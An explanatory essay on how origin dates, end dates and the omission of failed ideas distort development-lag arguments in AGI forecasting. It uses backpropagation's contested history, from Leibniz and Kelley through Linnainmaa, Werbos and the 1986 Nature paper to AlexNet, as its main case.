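# How origin dates and the neglect of failed ideas distort estimates of AI development lags

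## What a development lag is and how it enters forecasts of AGI

A development lag is the number of years between an idea's first appearance and its arrival as working technology. Some forecasters use these lags to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. They ask how long earlier AI ideas took to mature and assume that the next one will take about as long. The method is appealing because it replaces speculation about the future with a count of past years. The count depends on which events mark the start and end of the lag, so two people who agree about every event in the history can get very different numbers.

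In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Most of the post concerns language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A language model is a kind of neural network, a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between these units. By learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, it becomes able to answer questions and write. Bouchard argued that such models will not grow into AGI, but that some other approach eventually will. Even if somebody thought of that approach soon, Bouchard argued, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception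 to a working system in seven years.

That last claim is about a lag. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who also doubts that language models lead to AGI, challenged it by pointing out that language models themselves went from obscurity to passing advanced examinations between 2018 and 2025. Bouchard answered the same day with a longer interval, and on 22 October with an even longer one.

| Idea | Origin date | End date | Lag |
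|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 2025, GPT-5 | 7 years |
| Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks | 1970 | 2011, AlexNet, an image-recognition network | 41 years |
| Connectionism, the attempt to model thought with networks of simple units | 1943 | 2016, the program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | 73 years |

The date for AlexNet is a year early. The network won its contest in 2012, and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another post on the same forum, also dates the paper to 2012. The middle figure should therefore be 42.

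A one-year error matters little when the figures range from 7 to 73, and Bouchard did not insist on any of them. Bouchard conceded that the original claim was an intuition from watching the field, and that whether progress looks fast or slow "depends where you start and end and what examples you choose". Maybe none of the comparisons was apt.

The three rows overlap, which is a somewhat deeper problem than the choice of examples. GPT-5 is a neural network trained with backpropagation, so if all three counts end with GPT-5 in 2025, the same technology has lags of 7, 55 and 82 years. The end dates also mark different kinds of events. AlexNet won a contest and AlphaGo beat a champion, while 2025 is just the year the conversation took place. No row ends with AGI, even though the argument was only about when AGI would arrive.

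### The definition

Written out, a lag is a subtraction:

$$L = E - O$$

Here *O* is the origin date, the year an idea counts as having begun, and *E* is the end date, the year it counts as having arrived. Both need a stated criterion, because an idea might begin with its first publication or its first working example, and might arrive with a demonstration, a product or widespread use.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer. His main example, neural networks, is one of the slow ones, "sixty years in the research making". He dates the first computational models of neurons to 1943, the type of unit still recognisable in today's networks to 1960, the success of deep networks at labelling images to 2012, and today's language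 models to about a decade after that. Sixty years fits the period from 1960 to the early 2020s, but other pairs of dates give 52 years (1960 to 2012), 69 (1943 to 2012) and nearly 80 (1943 to language models). Brooks does not say which pair he has in mind. The choice doesn't affect his warning against impatient predictions, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants to add the number to a calendar year.

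### Three ways of reasoning from a lag

Forecasters put lags to work in three arguments, which share a premise about history and differ over where AI stands now.

Bouchard's argument starts from an idea that nobody has had yet:

1. AGI requires at least one conceptual breakthrough, a new method or principle on which later systems will depend, and nobody has made it.
2. Earlier breakthroughs in AI took about *L* years from origin to arrival.
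3. The missing one will take about as long once somebody makes it.
4. So AGI is at least *L* years away, plus however long the discovery takes.

Suppose someone had the missing idea in October 2025. A lag of 7 years would then put AGI in 2032, a lag of 41 years in 2066, and a lag of 73 years in 2098. If the idea is still undiscovered, the wait for it must be added to the lag. Records of past lags give no information about that wait, because a lag is measured from the origin date. The two periods are easy to confuse. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, for instance, holds that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries that show no sign of being close and could easily take many decades. Those decades fall mostly before the origin date, so estimating them requires separate evidence.

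Premise 1 is also less secure than a list of current failings suggests, because solving an open problem may not require a new idea. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* includes reliability and coping with novelty among the open problems it describes. On reliability, it cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who said in 2023 that his Tesla seems to do everything but clearly still has a long way to go before it does so dependably. Engineers might make systems reliable through many improvements to existing methods, in which case the history of breakthroughs would be the wrong history to consult.

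A forecaster who thinks that the needed idea already exists will count from its date instead:

1. The breakthrough that AGI depends on happened in year *O*.
2. Breakthroughs in AI take about *L* years to arrive.
3. So AGI will come around the year *O* + *L*.

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* comes close to the opening premise. Based on changes to the design of language models that were already under way, it states, "There may not need to be any other breakthroughs." If the origin date is 2018, a lag of 41 years would put AGI in 2059, and a lag of 7 years would put it in 2025, which has already passed.

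That failure shows a correction that the simple sum leaves out. Waiting uses up some of the lag, but it is also evidence that the lag is long. An idea that is eight years old and has not arrived cannot have a lag of seven years, so only the longer lags in the record remain possible for it. The three forum figures are not a proper sample, but they can illustrate the arithmetic. Their average is about 40 years, which puts the arrival of a 2018 idea in 2058. By 2026, the 7-year lag is ruled out, and the average of the other two is 57 years, which moves the date to 2075.

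Bouchard also reasoned this way about language models, assuming for the sake of argument that they are the path to AGI. Seven years had already passed without AGI, and people who expected it soon mostly thought it would take another two to seven. Even on their assumptions, the lag would be 9 to 14 years. Bouchard made a similar count for two Turing Award winners with their own research programmes. Yann LeCun published his roadmap in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more, which implies a lag of at least 12 years. Richard Sutton's plan also dates from 2022, and he gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though Bouchard was unsure whether "understanding" meant being able to build it. These last figures are lags only in a loose sense, because neither programme has reached its aim and the end dates are the researchers' own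 hopes. Bouchard advised treating them as goals.

The remaining argument is the one that favours short timelines:

1. Recent AI ideas arrived in fewer years than older ones did.
2. Whatever shortened their lags, such as more computing power, better software and more money, is still at work.
3. So the next idea will arrive quickly, perhaps more quickly than any before it.

Most of the fall in the table's lags, from 73 years for the idea of 1943 to 41 for 1970 and 7 for 2018, comes from leaving out ideas that have not yet arrived. An idea from 2018 that had arrived by 2025 must have taken seven years or less, while one that will take forty is not in the table yet. The newest successes would therefore have short lags even if development had never sped up. Premise 1 needs better support than a list of successes in order of date. This problem does not affect premise 2, for which Byrnes argued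 directly by pointing to resources that researchers lacked in 2018.

All three arguments, as people usually put them, work with a single typical lag. Bouchard's claim was about a very small probability, and a typical value cannot settle that. What the claim needs is the whole spread of lags, together with a view on when the right idea began or will begin:

$$P(\text{AGI by year } T) = \sum_{o \le T} P(O = o) \times P(L \le T - o)$$

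In words: for every year *o* in which the right idea might have its origin, take the probability that it did or will, multiply it by the probability that its lag is short enough to end by year *T*, and add up the results. The seven-year limit applies only to an idea from 2025. If the right idea has been sitting in an obscure paper since 2000, what counts for a forecast to 2032 is the chance of a lag of 32 years or less, which is a much weaker demand. Bouchard recognised this, wrote that the overall chance depends on whether and when somebody conceived the right approach, and called that "basically unknowable". It is hard to see how the overall chance can then be known to lie below one in a thousand, yet Bouchard gave that figure again in November, in Bouchard (2025), *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. (The formula also assumes that lags have the same spread whatever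 the origin year. Anyone who believes that they are shortening has to let the second factor change with *o*.)

Many forecasts, including cautious ones, don't use development lags. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of 20 years until AI can do all remote work, based largely on extrapolating trends in AI's economic impact and expecting them to slow. A flaw in the reasoning from lags would not change an estimate like this.

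### Four choices behind any figure

Anybody who produces a typical lag has made four decisions on the way, sometimes without noticing.

One is the origin date. An earlier origin lengthens the measured lag, but its effect on a forecast of AGI depends on whether the needed idea already exists. If the idea is still missing, a longer typical lag makes the forecast date later. If it already exists, moving its own origin from 2018 back to 1970 while keeping *L* fixed makes the forecast date 48 years earlier.

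The end date of a lag can matter as much as the start date. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) finds that major technologies took decades or centuries to make their predecessors obsolete, but it counts from the first practical invention, which is roughly where Brooks's ten to twenty years end. The two figures therefore cover roughly consecutive periods and are not rival estimates of the same lag.

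A lag for AGI also needs an end date, and people disagree even about whether that date is in the future. Bouchard requires a system that equals humans in how little data it needs to learn, in reliability, in adaptability and in originality. Nuño Sempere replied under the post that this standard is too high, since a system could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people do. Bouchard notes that the economist Tyler Cowen applied the term to o3, an OpenAI model that already existed at the time. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a debate about when the United States economy will grow by more than 5% a year. Matthew Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years away, and Ege Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more. Lags that end in a laboratory demonstration are a poor guide to the timing of an economic change like this, and using them will tend to make the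 forecast too early.

The average also depends on which ideas are listed. Every row of the forum table comes from the history of neural networks, so the table covers a single success story, divided at different points. A list that included other approaches to AI could have a higher or lower average, and nobody can tell which without compiling it.

Finally, anyone who averages lags has to decide how to count ideas that have not arrived. Brooks sat through a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and he now takes driverless taxis in San Francisco, where ordinary cars still far outnumber them. If arrival means widespread use, the self-driving car had not arrived by 2025, so its lag is at least 38 years. Leaving it out makes the average too short, and so does entering it as 38, though by less. An idea that has failed for good has no lag to enter. It belongs in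 a separate estimate of the chance that an idea arrives at all, and a forecast that leaves out this chance assumes that the idea AGI needs will succeed.

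## Choosing the origin date: the case of backpropagation

Bouchard measures backpropagation's lag from 1970, when a student in Helsinki finished a master's thesis on rounding errors. The lag is 42 years once AlexNet's date is corrected to 2012. Other writers would start it in 1960, 1974, 1982 or 1986, and counting the underlying mathematics would move the start back to 1676. Almost everyone agrees on what happened in those years, but they disagree about how much of a method has to exist, and who has to know about it, before it counts as an idea in AI. Judging these dates takes some knowledge of how backpropagation works.

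### How backpropagation works

Each connection in a neural network multiplies the number that passes through it by an adjustable weight. To train the network, a program changes the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers. It therefore has to calculate how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. This rate is the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The full list of these derivatives is called the gradient, and backpropagation is a way of computing it.

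The smallest network that shows the method has one input *x*, one unit in the middle with the value *h*, one output *y* and two weights:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h = w_2 w_1 x$$

The middle unit is a hidden unit: the task supplies a right answer for the output but none for *h*. The loss measures how far the output is from the target *t*:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = 3 and *t* = 5. The forward pass runs the network as usual and gives *h* = 2 and *y* = 6. The output is too high by 1, and the loss is 0.5. The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the input:

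1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is *y* − *t* = 1.
2. The output is *w*₂ times *h*, so the derivative for *w*₂ is 1 × *h* = 2.
3. For the same reason, the derivative for the hidden value *h* is 1 × *w*₂ = 3.
4. The hidden value is *w*₁ times *x*, so the derivative for *w*₁ is 3 × *x* = 3.

Both weights have positive derivatives, so lowering either one lowers the loss. In gradient descent, the program subtracts a small multiple of each derivative from its weight. With a multiple of 0.1, *w*₁ falls to 1.7 and *w*₂ to 2.8, the output becomes 4.76, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.03. Repeating the two passes brings the output even closer to 5.

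In useful networks, each unit also puts its total input through a curved function before sending the result on. Without the curve, the two weights could do no more than a single weight of 6. The backward pass then also multiplies by the slope of the curve at each unit. A unit that simply jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero on either side of the jump, so it blocks the error signal completely. Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s used such units.

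Nothing so far goes beyond school calculus. The invention lies in the order of the work, and two weights are too few to show why the order matters. A chain of 100 weights shows it. Somebody who worked out each derivative separately would need 5,050 multiplications, even with all the values from the forward pass to hand. The backward pass keeps a running product, δ, and reuses it:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_k} = \delta_k\, h_{k-1}, \qquad \delta_{k-1} = \delta_k\, w_k$$

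Here *h*ₖ₋₁ is the value that enters weight *k*, and δ starts at the output as *y* − *t*. This takes 199 multiplications.

The saving is far greater where connections branch. A network with one input, five hidden layers of ten units and one output has only 420 connections, but they form 100,000 different routes from input to output. The chain rule, written out in full, adds up one product for every route, while a backward pass deals with each connection once. The mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012) notes in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation* that the effort of the full expansion typically grows exponentially with depth.

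Another obvious way to compute the gradient is to change each weight slightly and run the network again, which takes a million and one runs for a million weights. Griewank quotes a 1982 observation by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that, with careful reuse of shared quantities, computing a function and its gradient usually takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Numerical analysts call the general form of backpropagation *reverse mode*. The survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* contrasts it with forward mode, which needs a separate pass for every input, while reverse mode needs only one pass in total. Reverse mode uses more memory, because the program has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

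### From the chain rule to flight paths

The earliest candidate is the chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function inside another as a product and justifies every step of the backward pass. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, traces it to a memoir that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in 1676. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks and has spent years arguing about who deserves credit for them. Counting from Leibniz's memoir to AlexNet's win in 2012 gives a lag of 336 years, which is useless to a forecaster because almost any technique that uses calculus would have a similar lag. Schmidhuber doesn't date backpropagation to 1676 either. He describes it as the efficient way of applying the chain rule to large networks and points out that there are many inefficient ways.

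Engineers working on control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time, came much closer around 1960. Henry Kelley's *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* (1960) improved a flight path by repeated small steps down the gradient. His example was a spacecraft with a solar sail travelling from Earth's orbit to that of Mars as fast as possible. A flight divides into stages much as a network divides into layers, and the steering at each stage corresponds to the weights. The error shows up only at the end, so the calculation runs backwards from there. Arthur Bryson followed in 1961 with a paper whose title the Chessprogramming wiki gives as *A gradient method for optimizing multi-stage allocation processes*. Stuart Dreyfus soon simplified the derivation so that it needed only the chain rule.

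According to Schmidhuber, these methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it using a complete table of how every quantity in one depended on every quantity in the other. He notes two shortcomings, which are that the methods did not provide for links that skip a stage and did not save computation where links were missing.

These limits on generality and speed matter less for neural networks than they may seem to. In a plain layered network, every connection runs between neighbouring layers, so a stage-by-stage calculation gives the correct gradient. Both of the main demonstrations that made backpropagation famous in 1986 used plain layered networks. The engineers mostly lacked the idea of training a network. In *Who invented backpropagation*, Schmidhuber (2014) called Dreyfus's derivation a simpler version of "this backpropagation method" and allowed that the missing refinements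 might have seemed obvious at the time, but by 2022 he was calling Kelley's work a precursor.

Dating backpropagation by its name would give a different origin. In 1962, Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early type of neural network called the perceptron, wrote about "back-propagating errors" through a network with a hidden layer. His units were all-or-nothing, so he had no slopes to multiply, and he used rules of thumb to decide which hidden units were responsible for a mistake. A 50-year lag from Rosenblatt to AlexNet would therefore be counted from the first use of the phrase, not from the invention of the method.

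In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari, in Japan, proposed training neural networks with many layers by gradient descent, all layers at once. He had neither the term "backpropagation" nor the efficient algorithm it now refers to. With his student Saito he trained a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. Schmidhuber judges backpropagation to be generally more efficient than Amari's procedure, at least for learning from examples with known answers. Amari's work makes it hard to arrange the history as a series of successive steps, because he applied gradients to neural networks three years before the thesis that most people credit with the algorithm.

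### The case for 1970

Seppo Linnainmaa, the student in Helsinki, was studying rounding errors, not machine learning. A computer keeps only so many digits of each number, so nearly every operation introduces a tiny error, and he wanted to know how much each error would alter the final result. Training a network involves working out the same thing for each weight. Griewank, who interviewed him decades later, reports that Linnainmaa thought of the answer on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park.

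His method treats a calculation as a diagram in which every intermediate result is a point, with a line to each later result that uses it. The program goes through the diagram from the end to the beginning and computes, for each point *j*,

$$\bar{u}_j = \sum_i \bar{u}_i \, d_{ij}$$

where *ū*ⱼ is the effect of result *j* on the final answer, *d*ᵢⱼ is the derivative of result *i* with respect to result *j*, and the sum covers every result *i* that uses *j* directly. Step 3 of the two-weight example, 1 × 3, is this formula with a single term. Links that skip a stage just add a term, and missing links cost nothing. The formula covers any calculation whose steps have derivatives, whatever its layout.

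Schmidhuber bases his case for 1970 on that generality. The thesis describes the procedure that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used neural network packages, now run. He argues that credit for a method should go to whoever published it first, not to people who later publish it without citing the original. In his view, the famous 1986 paper was an experimental study of a known method. He acknowledges that his histories feature his own team's work prominently and that this may look like a conflict of interest. The conflict is milder here because he doesn't claim to have invented backpropagation.

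Publication is a weak basis for dating backpropagation to Linnainmaa's thesis. He wrote it in Finnish, and some of its results appeared in English in 1976. Griewank says that Linnainmaa never promoted them as an efficient way to compute gradients, so there was "little resonance" until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. The thesis also makes no reference to neural networks, as Schmidhuber himself wrote in 2014. Linnainmaa may not have been the first, either. Griewank credits a chemical engineer named Ostrowski with finding and using the technique some five years before him, although the publication Griewank cites for this dates from 1971. If first use counts as the origin, the efficient algorithm may date from 1965.

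### Werbos, in 1974 and again in 1982

Paul Werbos brought the algorithm and the application together. He later recalled that he had the method by about 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, but could not interest his committee in it. He earned his doctorate in 1974 with a thesis that used the method to fit a model for political forecasting. How far the thesis deals with neural networks is a matter of judgement. Schmidhuber finds "some preliminary" discussion of them in one subsection and places the first proper application in 1981.

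The later paper is dated both 1981 and 1982. Schmidhuber's 2022 history places Werbos's proposal to train networks this way in 1982. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the paper in a 1982 volume but links to a copy whose file name includes the date September 1981, which probably explains the difference. The extra year hardly matters, but the title may have made the paper easier to overlook. *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* appeared in a collection on system modelling and optimisation, so a researcher looking for ways to train a neural network had little reason to read it.

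### The case for 1986

The paper that most people cite, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, appeared in *Nature* on 9 October 1986. In it, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) set out the forward and backward passes in a few equations and then showed what hidden units could learn.

One of their networks had to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was the same read from either end. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do this. Theirs had two hidden units and found a solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. The weights from mirrored positions became equal in size and opposite in sign, so symmetrical patterns cancelled out. The sizes for the three mirrored pairs were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other pattern cancelled.

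The other network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to produce the right relatives. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the remaining four right. Every person had a separate input unit, so the inputs did not show which people were similar. One hidden unit still learned to separate the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family.

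Rumelhart and colleagues called their procedure new. They credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently, but their four references include nothing by Linnainmaa, Werbos or the control engineers. Schmidhuber objects to this omission, and as a complaint about credit, his objection seems fair. He raised it again over Geoffrey Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation* (2020), whose headline said his work made it popular.

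The argument for 1986 as an origin date depends on what people in the field had reason to believe, not on who invented the method. A gradient shows which small changes to a network would reduce its error, but following it can leave the network in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Nobody could tell from the algorithm alone how often that would happen. When Rumelhart explained the method to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck, and he returned to it only after a rival approach had disappointed him. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that in their published experiments, networks very rarely got stuck in a minimum much worse than the best one, and that adding a few connections usually fixed the ones that did. The paper therefore supplied evidence that the method was worth using, which no derivation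 could have given.

There are two objections to using 1986 as the origin date. First, according to Schmidhuber, Amari's network had learned useful internal representations about two decades earlier, so the 1986 demonstration was more notable for persuading researchers than for being new. Second, the field accepted the method gradually. Before 2010, many researchers still thought that networks with many layers needed a separate preparatory stage of training, and Schmidhuber credits his own team with showing in 2010 that plain backpropagation was enough. Someone who counts from the field's acceptance of backpropagation for deep networks could therefore choose 2010, which would make the lag to 2012 two years.

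### Priority and influence

Distinguishing two meanings of "origin" resolves much of the dispute. Priority belongs to whoever stated an idea first, and influence (sometimes called paternity) to whoever passed it on to the people who used it. Linnainmaa has a strong claim to priority and almost none to influence, while the reverse is true of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Werbos is harder to classify because he connected the algorithm with neural networks well before 1986 and some later researchers did learn it from him, but Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he had known nothing of Werbos's work.

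Researchers discovered backpropagation independently many times, which shows that the first discovery of an idea can have little to do with its spread. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, observes that people developed the calculation in many fields and under several names. Griewank lists many of these discoveries. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at the method in 1980, when his supervisor asked him for a program that would write efficient derivative code. Griewank rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself, even though the *Nature* paper, then less than a year old, was already drawing attention among neural-network researchers.

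A lag counted from 1970 includes years when the people who would eventually use Linnainmaa's idea were not working on it, because they had not heard of it. Those years still belong in some calculations, since obscurity can delay an idea.

### Five criteria and five lags

The history suggests five tests for when an idea begins, each of which some candidate passes and another fails:

1. The mathematics exists. Leibniz's chain rule passes, and so would the foundations of countless other methods.
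2. An efficient algorithm exists. The control engineers had one for processes that run in stages, and Linnainmaa had one for calculations of any layout.
3. Somebody applies it to neural networks. Werbos did so tentatively in 1974 and explicitly by 1982.
4. The field can read it. A Finnish thesis fails this test, as does an unpublished American one for most purposes, while the 1982 paper passes it in a formal sense.
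5. A demonstration persuades others. The experiments of 1986 did this for networks with a few layers.

With the end date held at 2012, the candidates give the following lags.

| Origin date | Event | What existed from then on | Lag to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Kelley on flight paths | An efficient algorithm for staged processes | 52 years |
| 1970 | Linnainmaa's thesis | An efficient algorithm for any calculation | 42 years |
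| 1974 | Werbos's thesis | A first link to neural networks | 38 years |
| 1982 | Werbos's paper | A version that the field could read | 30 years |
| 1986 | Rumelhart and colleagues | A persuasive demonstration | 26 years |

The longest of these five lags is exactly twice the shortest, although the technology and the end date are the same for all of them. This spread is more troublesome than ordinary measurement error because all five lags are defensible. Better archives could show whether Ostrowski had the algorithm in 1965, but not whether an algorithm counts as an idea in AI before anyone has tried it on a neural network.

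### Why the search keeps finding earlier origins

Most histories of a technology use backward tracing: they start from something that succeeded and look back for its origins. If the origin is the earliest precursor anyone has found, then it is a minimum,

$$O = \min(o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n)$$

and each further precursor *o* either leaves the minimum where it was or lowers it. More research can therefore lengthen the lag but never shorten it, unless somebody shows that an accepted precursor did not really contain the idea.

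The origin of backpropagation is still disputed. *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the Soviet engineer Alexander Galushkin with the invention, citing a book that went to the printer in February 1974 and related papers from 1972. The post is a poor guide to the dispute. It omits Linnainmaa, calls for renaming the algorithm after Galushkin, and infers from a six-month gap that Werbos cannot have worked independently, which does not follow. But if it describes the papers accurately, the efficient algorithm was first applied to neural networks in 1972 rather than 1974, and the lag grows from 38 years to 40.

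Hindsight also loosens the standard for what counts as a precursor. A reader who knows how neural networks learn can recognise backpropagation in a study of rounding errors that nobody in 1970 would have put on a list of promising AI ideas. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who collect past lags to apply them to ideas whose success is still uncertain and which no one can yet view with hindsight.

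Historians and rival claimants have examined the origins of famous old methods for decades, while recent methods often still carry the date of the paper that made them known. That difference alone would make lags seem to shrink over time. The 7-year lag for language models, for example, counts from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, but Schmidhuber traces a version of the underlying network design to his own work of 1991. Counted from then, the lag to 2025 would be 34 years. Schmidhuber has an obvious stake in this claim, and other researchers may reject it, but a comparison between old and new ideas is fair only if the origins of both have been examined equally closely.

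Popular histories err in the other direction because they tend to credit the people who made an idea famous. Schmidhuber complains, with some reason, about accounts in which neural networks were abandoned in 1969 until a new generation revived them in the 1980s. A forecaster who takes origin dates from such accounts will get shorter lags than one who takes them from priority disputes.

### Matching the date to the question

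A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by deciding which future event to measure the lag from and then dating past ideas from the same kind of event.

Bouchard's argument concerns an idea that nobody has had yet, and the lag starts when somebody has it. The matching event for backpropagation is the first full statement of the algorithm, however obscure, so Bouchard's choice of 1970 was reasonable and the lag is 42 years. The lag should include the years of neglect, because the next idea may also spend years in a thesis that no one reads. If the staged version of 1960 was already complete enough, the lag is 52 years.

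Someone who believes that a recent demonstration has already won over the field should count from 1986. If the demonstration took place in 2026 and this one case were typical, a lag of 26 years would put arrival in 2052. A lag of 42 years would put it in 2068, but that lag includes 16 years of obscurity, a stage the new idea has already passed.

Forecasting is harder when the forecaster suspects that the necessary idea already exists unnoticed in another discipline, as the control engineers' method did. The relevant lags are then those measured from 1960 and 1970, but the forecaster does not know when the new idea originated, so the forecast has to allow for many possible starting years.

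Whichever kind of event the forecaster picks as the origin, they have to use it for every idea in the record. If they date one method from an obscure thesis and another from a celebrated paper, the average lag mixes two different intervals and can't sensibly be added to the date of any future event.

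## Choosing the end date: demonstration, product or widespread use

Every lag in the backpropagation table ends in 2012, when AlexNet won its contest. By then, banks had been using neural networks to catch credit card fraud for twenty years, and another ten would pass before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each of these events has some claim to be the moment when backpropagation arrived, because people use "arrival" for at least four things:

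1. A convincing laboratory result: researchers show that the idea works on a problem that others in the field consider hard.
2. First commercial use: a customer pays for a system that depends on the idea and puts it to work.
3. Widespread use: systems based on the idea do a large share of some job, or a large share of the public uses them.
4. A measurable economic effect: costs, output or employment change because of the idea.

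### How long each stage takes, according to Brooks

In an essay on time scales posted on 1 August 2026, Brooks says people make bad predictions because they see fast progress on one time scale and expect it on another. Three of his four scales are stages of development.

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with | Brooks's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A new idea | A really solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
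| Deployment | A solidly engineered product | Mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Economic change | Deployment at scale | A reshaped world economy | Over 50 years |

His remaining scale is hype, which can change much faster. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later almost every AI advertisement he could find there was for them. A forecaster who dates an idea's arrival to the year everybody starts talking about it is measuring hype.

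Adding the three minimum figures gives 80 years from a new idea to a changed economy. Brooks does not add them, and the sum would be unreliable. It would be too low because it omits the engineering that turns a laboratory demonstration into a solid product, for which he gives no figure. That stage took decades for self-driving cars. Brooks heard about the Munich car in 1987. A 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, made people think that such cars might be practical, and he first rode in one on a highway in 2012. But the sum may also count twenty years twice, because the fifty years of deployment may include the earlier twenty.

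The figures are one experienced roboticist's judgement, not averages from a data set. For software, Brooks gives the example of Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. The 21 years from Linux to Microsoft fit his rule, but adoption by a long-standing rival is a late sign of success, since Android phones, which run on Linux, were already common by 2012. His own work also shows how much the research stage can vary. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes contributing to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots but took thirty years to start becoming practical.

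One reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. He replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", which people had also made about all his examples. That history is a good reason to demand evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't rule one out. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, four years after OpenAI's first GPT model, and attracted a mass audience within months. If widespread use means having many users, that was far quicker than 20 years. Brooks has a stricter standard in mind, since he blames the slow pace partly on businesses that don't want to change how they work.

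He also places language models at the end of the research stage, so his sixty years for neural networks cover only research, and the decades of deployment come afterward. Someone who treats ChatGPT as the arrival of widespread use would say that much of the deployment stage is already over.

### When backpropagation arrived

The 1986 experiments on symmetry and family trees were a convincing laboratory result by the standards of the time. Backpropagation's lag to 1986 is 16 years from Linnainmaa's thesis and 12 from Werbos's, both within Brooks's range of ten to twenty years. The experiments could also mark the origin date, because a demonstration can complete the search for a method and begin the work of applying it. A forecaster can use them as the origin or the end date, but should not mix the two uses in one average.

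The best-known early commercial use is an AT&T system that read the amounts on bank cheques. It located possible amounts, cut the writing into pieces of ink, and used a neural network to judge which character each piece or group of pieces might be. It then discarded any reading that could not be a sum of money and chose the best of the rest. On a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques, it read 50% correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 49%. According to *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, this was accurate enough to make the system worth buying, and a bank started using it in June 1996.

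Reports of how many cheques the system read differ by a factor of about thirty. The same paper gives millions per month, while *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives several million per day. Growth in use between the two papers may explain part of the gap. In a review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that the system read over 10% of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. All of these figures come from people who helped to build the system.

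Neural networks were used commercially to detect fraud before they were used to read cheques. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* dates Falcon, a neural-network system for detecting card fraud, to 1992. *Building neural networks* describes another fraud-detection network that went into service at Citigroup the same year and was, to the author's knowledge, the first in production at a major bank. About a year later, Falcon was monitoring close to 25 million accounts for nine large clients, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*.

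These systems count here only if they learned by backpropagation. HNC, the company that created Falcon, applied for a patent in September 1992. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), the resulting patent, describes a network with hidden units that learns by comparing its output with the desired one and adjusting its weights, and it cites the 1986 *Nature* paper. Backpropagation is therefore the likely method, although other training methods would fit the description. The patent also lists a February 1990 article about fraud-detection software at Chase, another bank, so even 1992 may be too late a date.

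Further research can find an earlier first commercial use, just as it can find an earlier origin, but an earlier end date shortens the lag rather than lengthening it.

AlexNet was a contest entry, so its success was a laboratory result, although on a far harder problem than the symmetry of six inputs. The 2012 ImageNet competition used about a million pictures from the web in 1,000 categories, and AlexNet almost halved the error rates of the best competing methods. LeCun and colleagues write in their review that most computer-vision researchers had ignored this kind of network until then. In the late 1990s, while banks were using the cheque readers, the machine-learning community had largely given up on backpropagation, partly out of fear that networks would get stuck in local minima. Commercial use therefore came well before the demonstration that convinced the field, the reverse of the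 order in Brooks's scheme.

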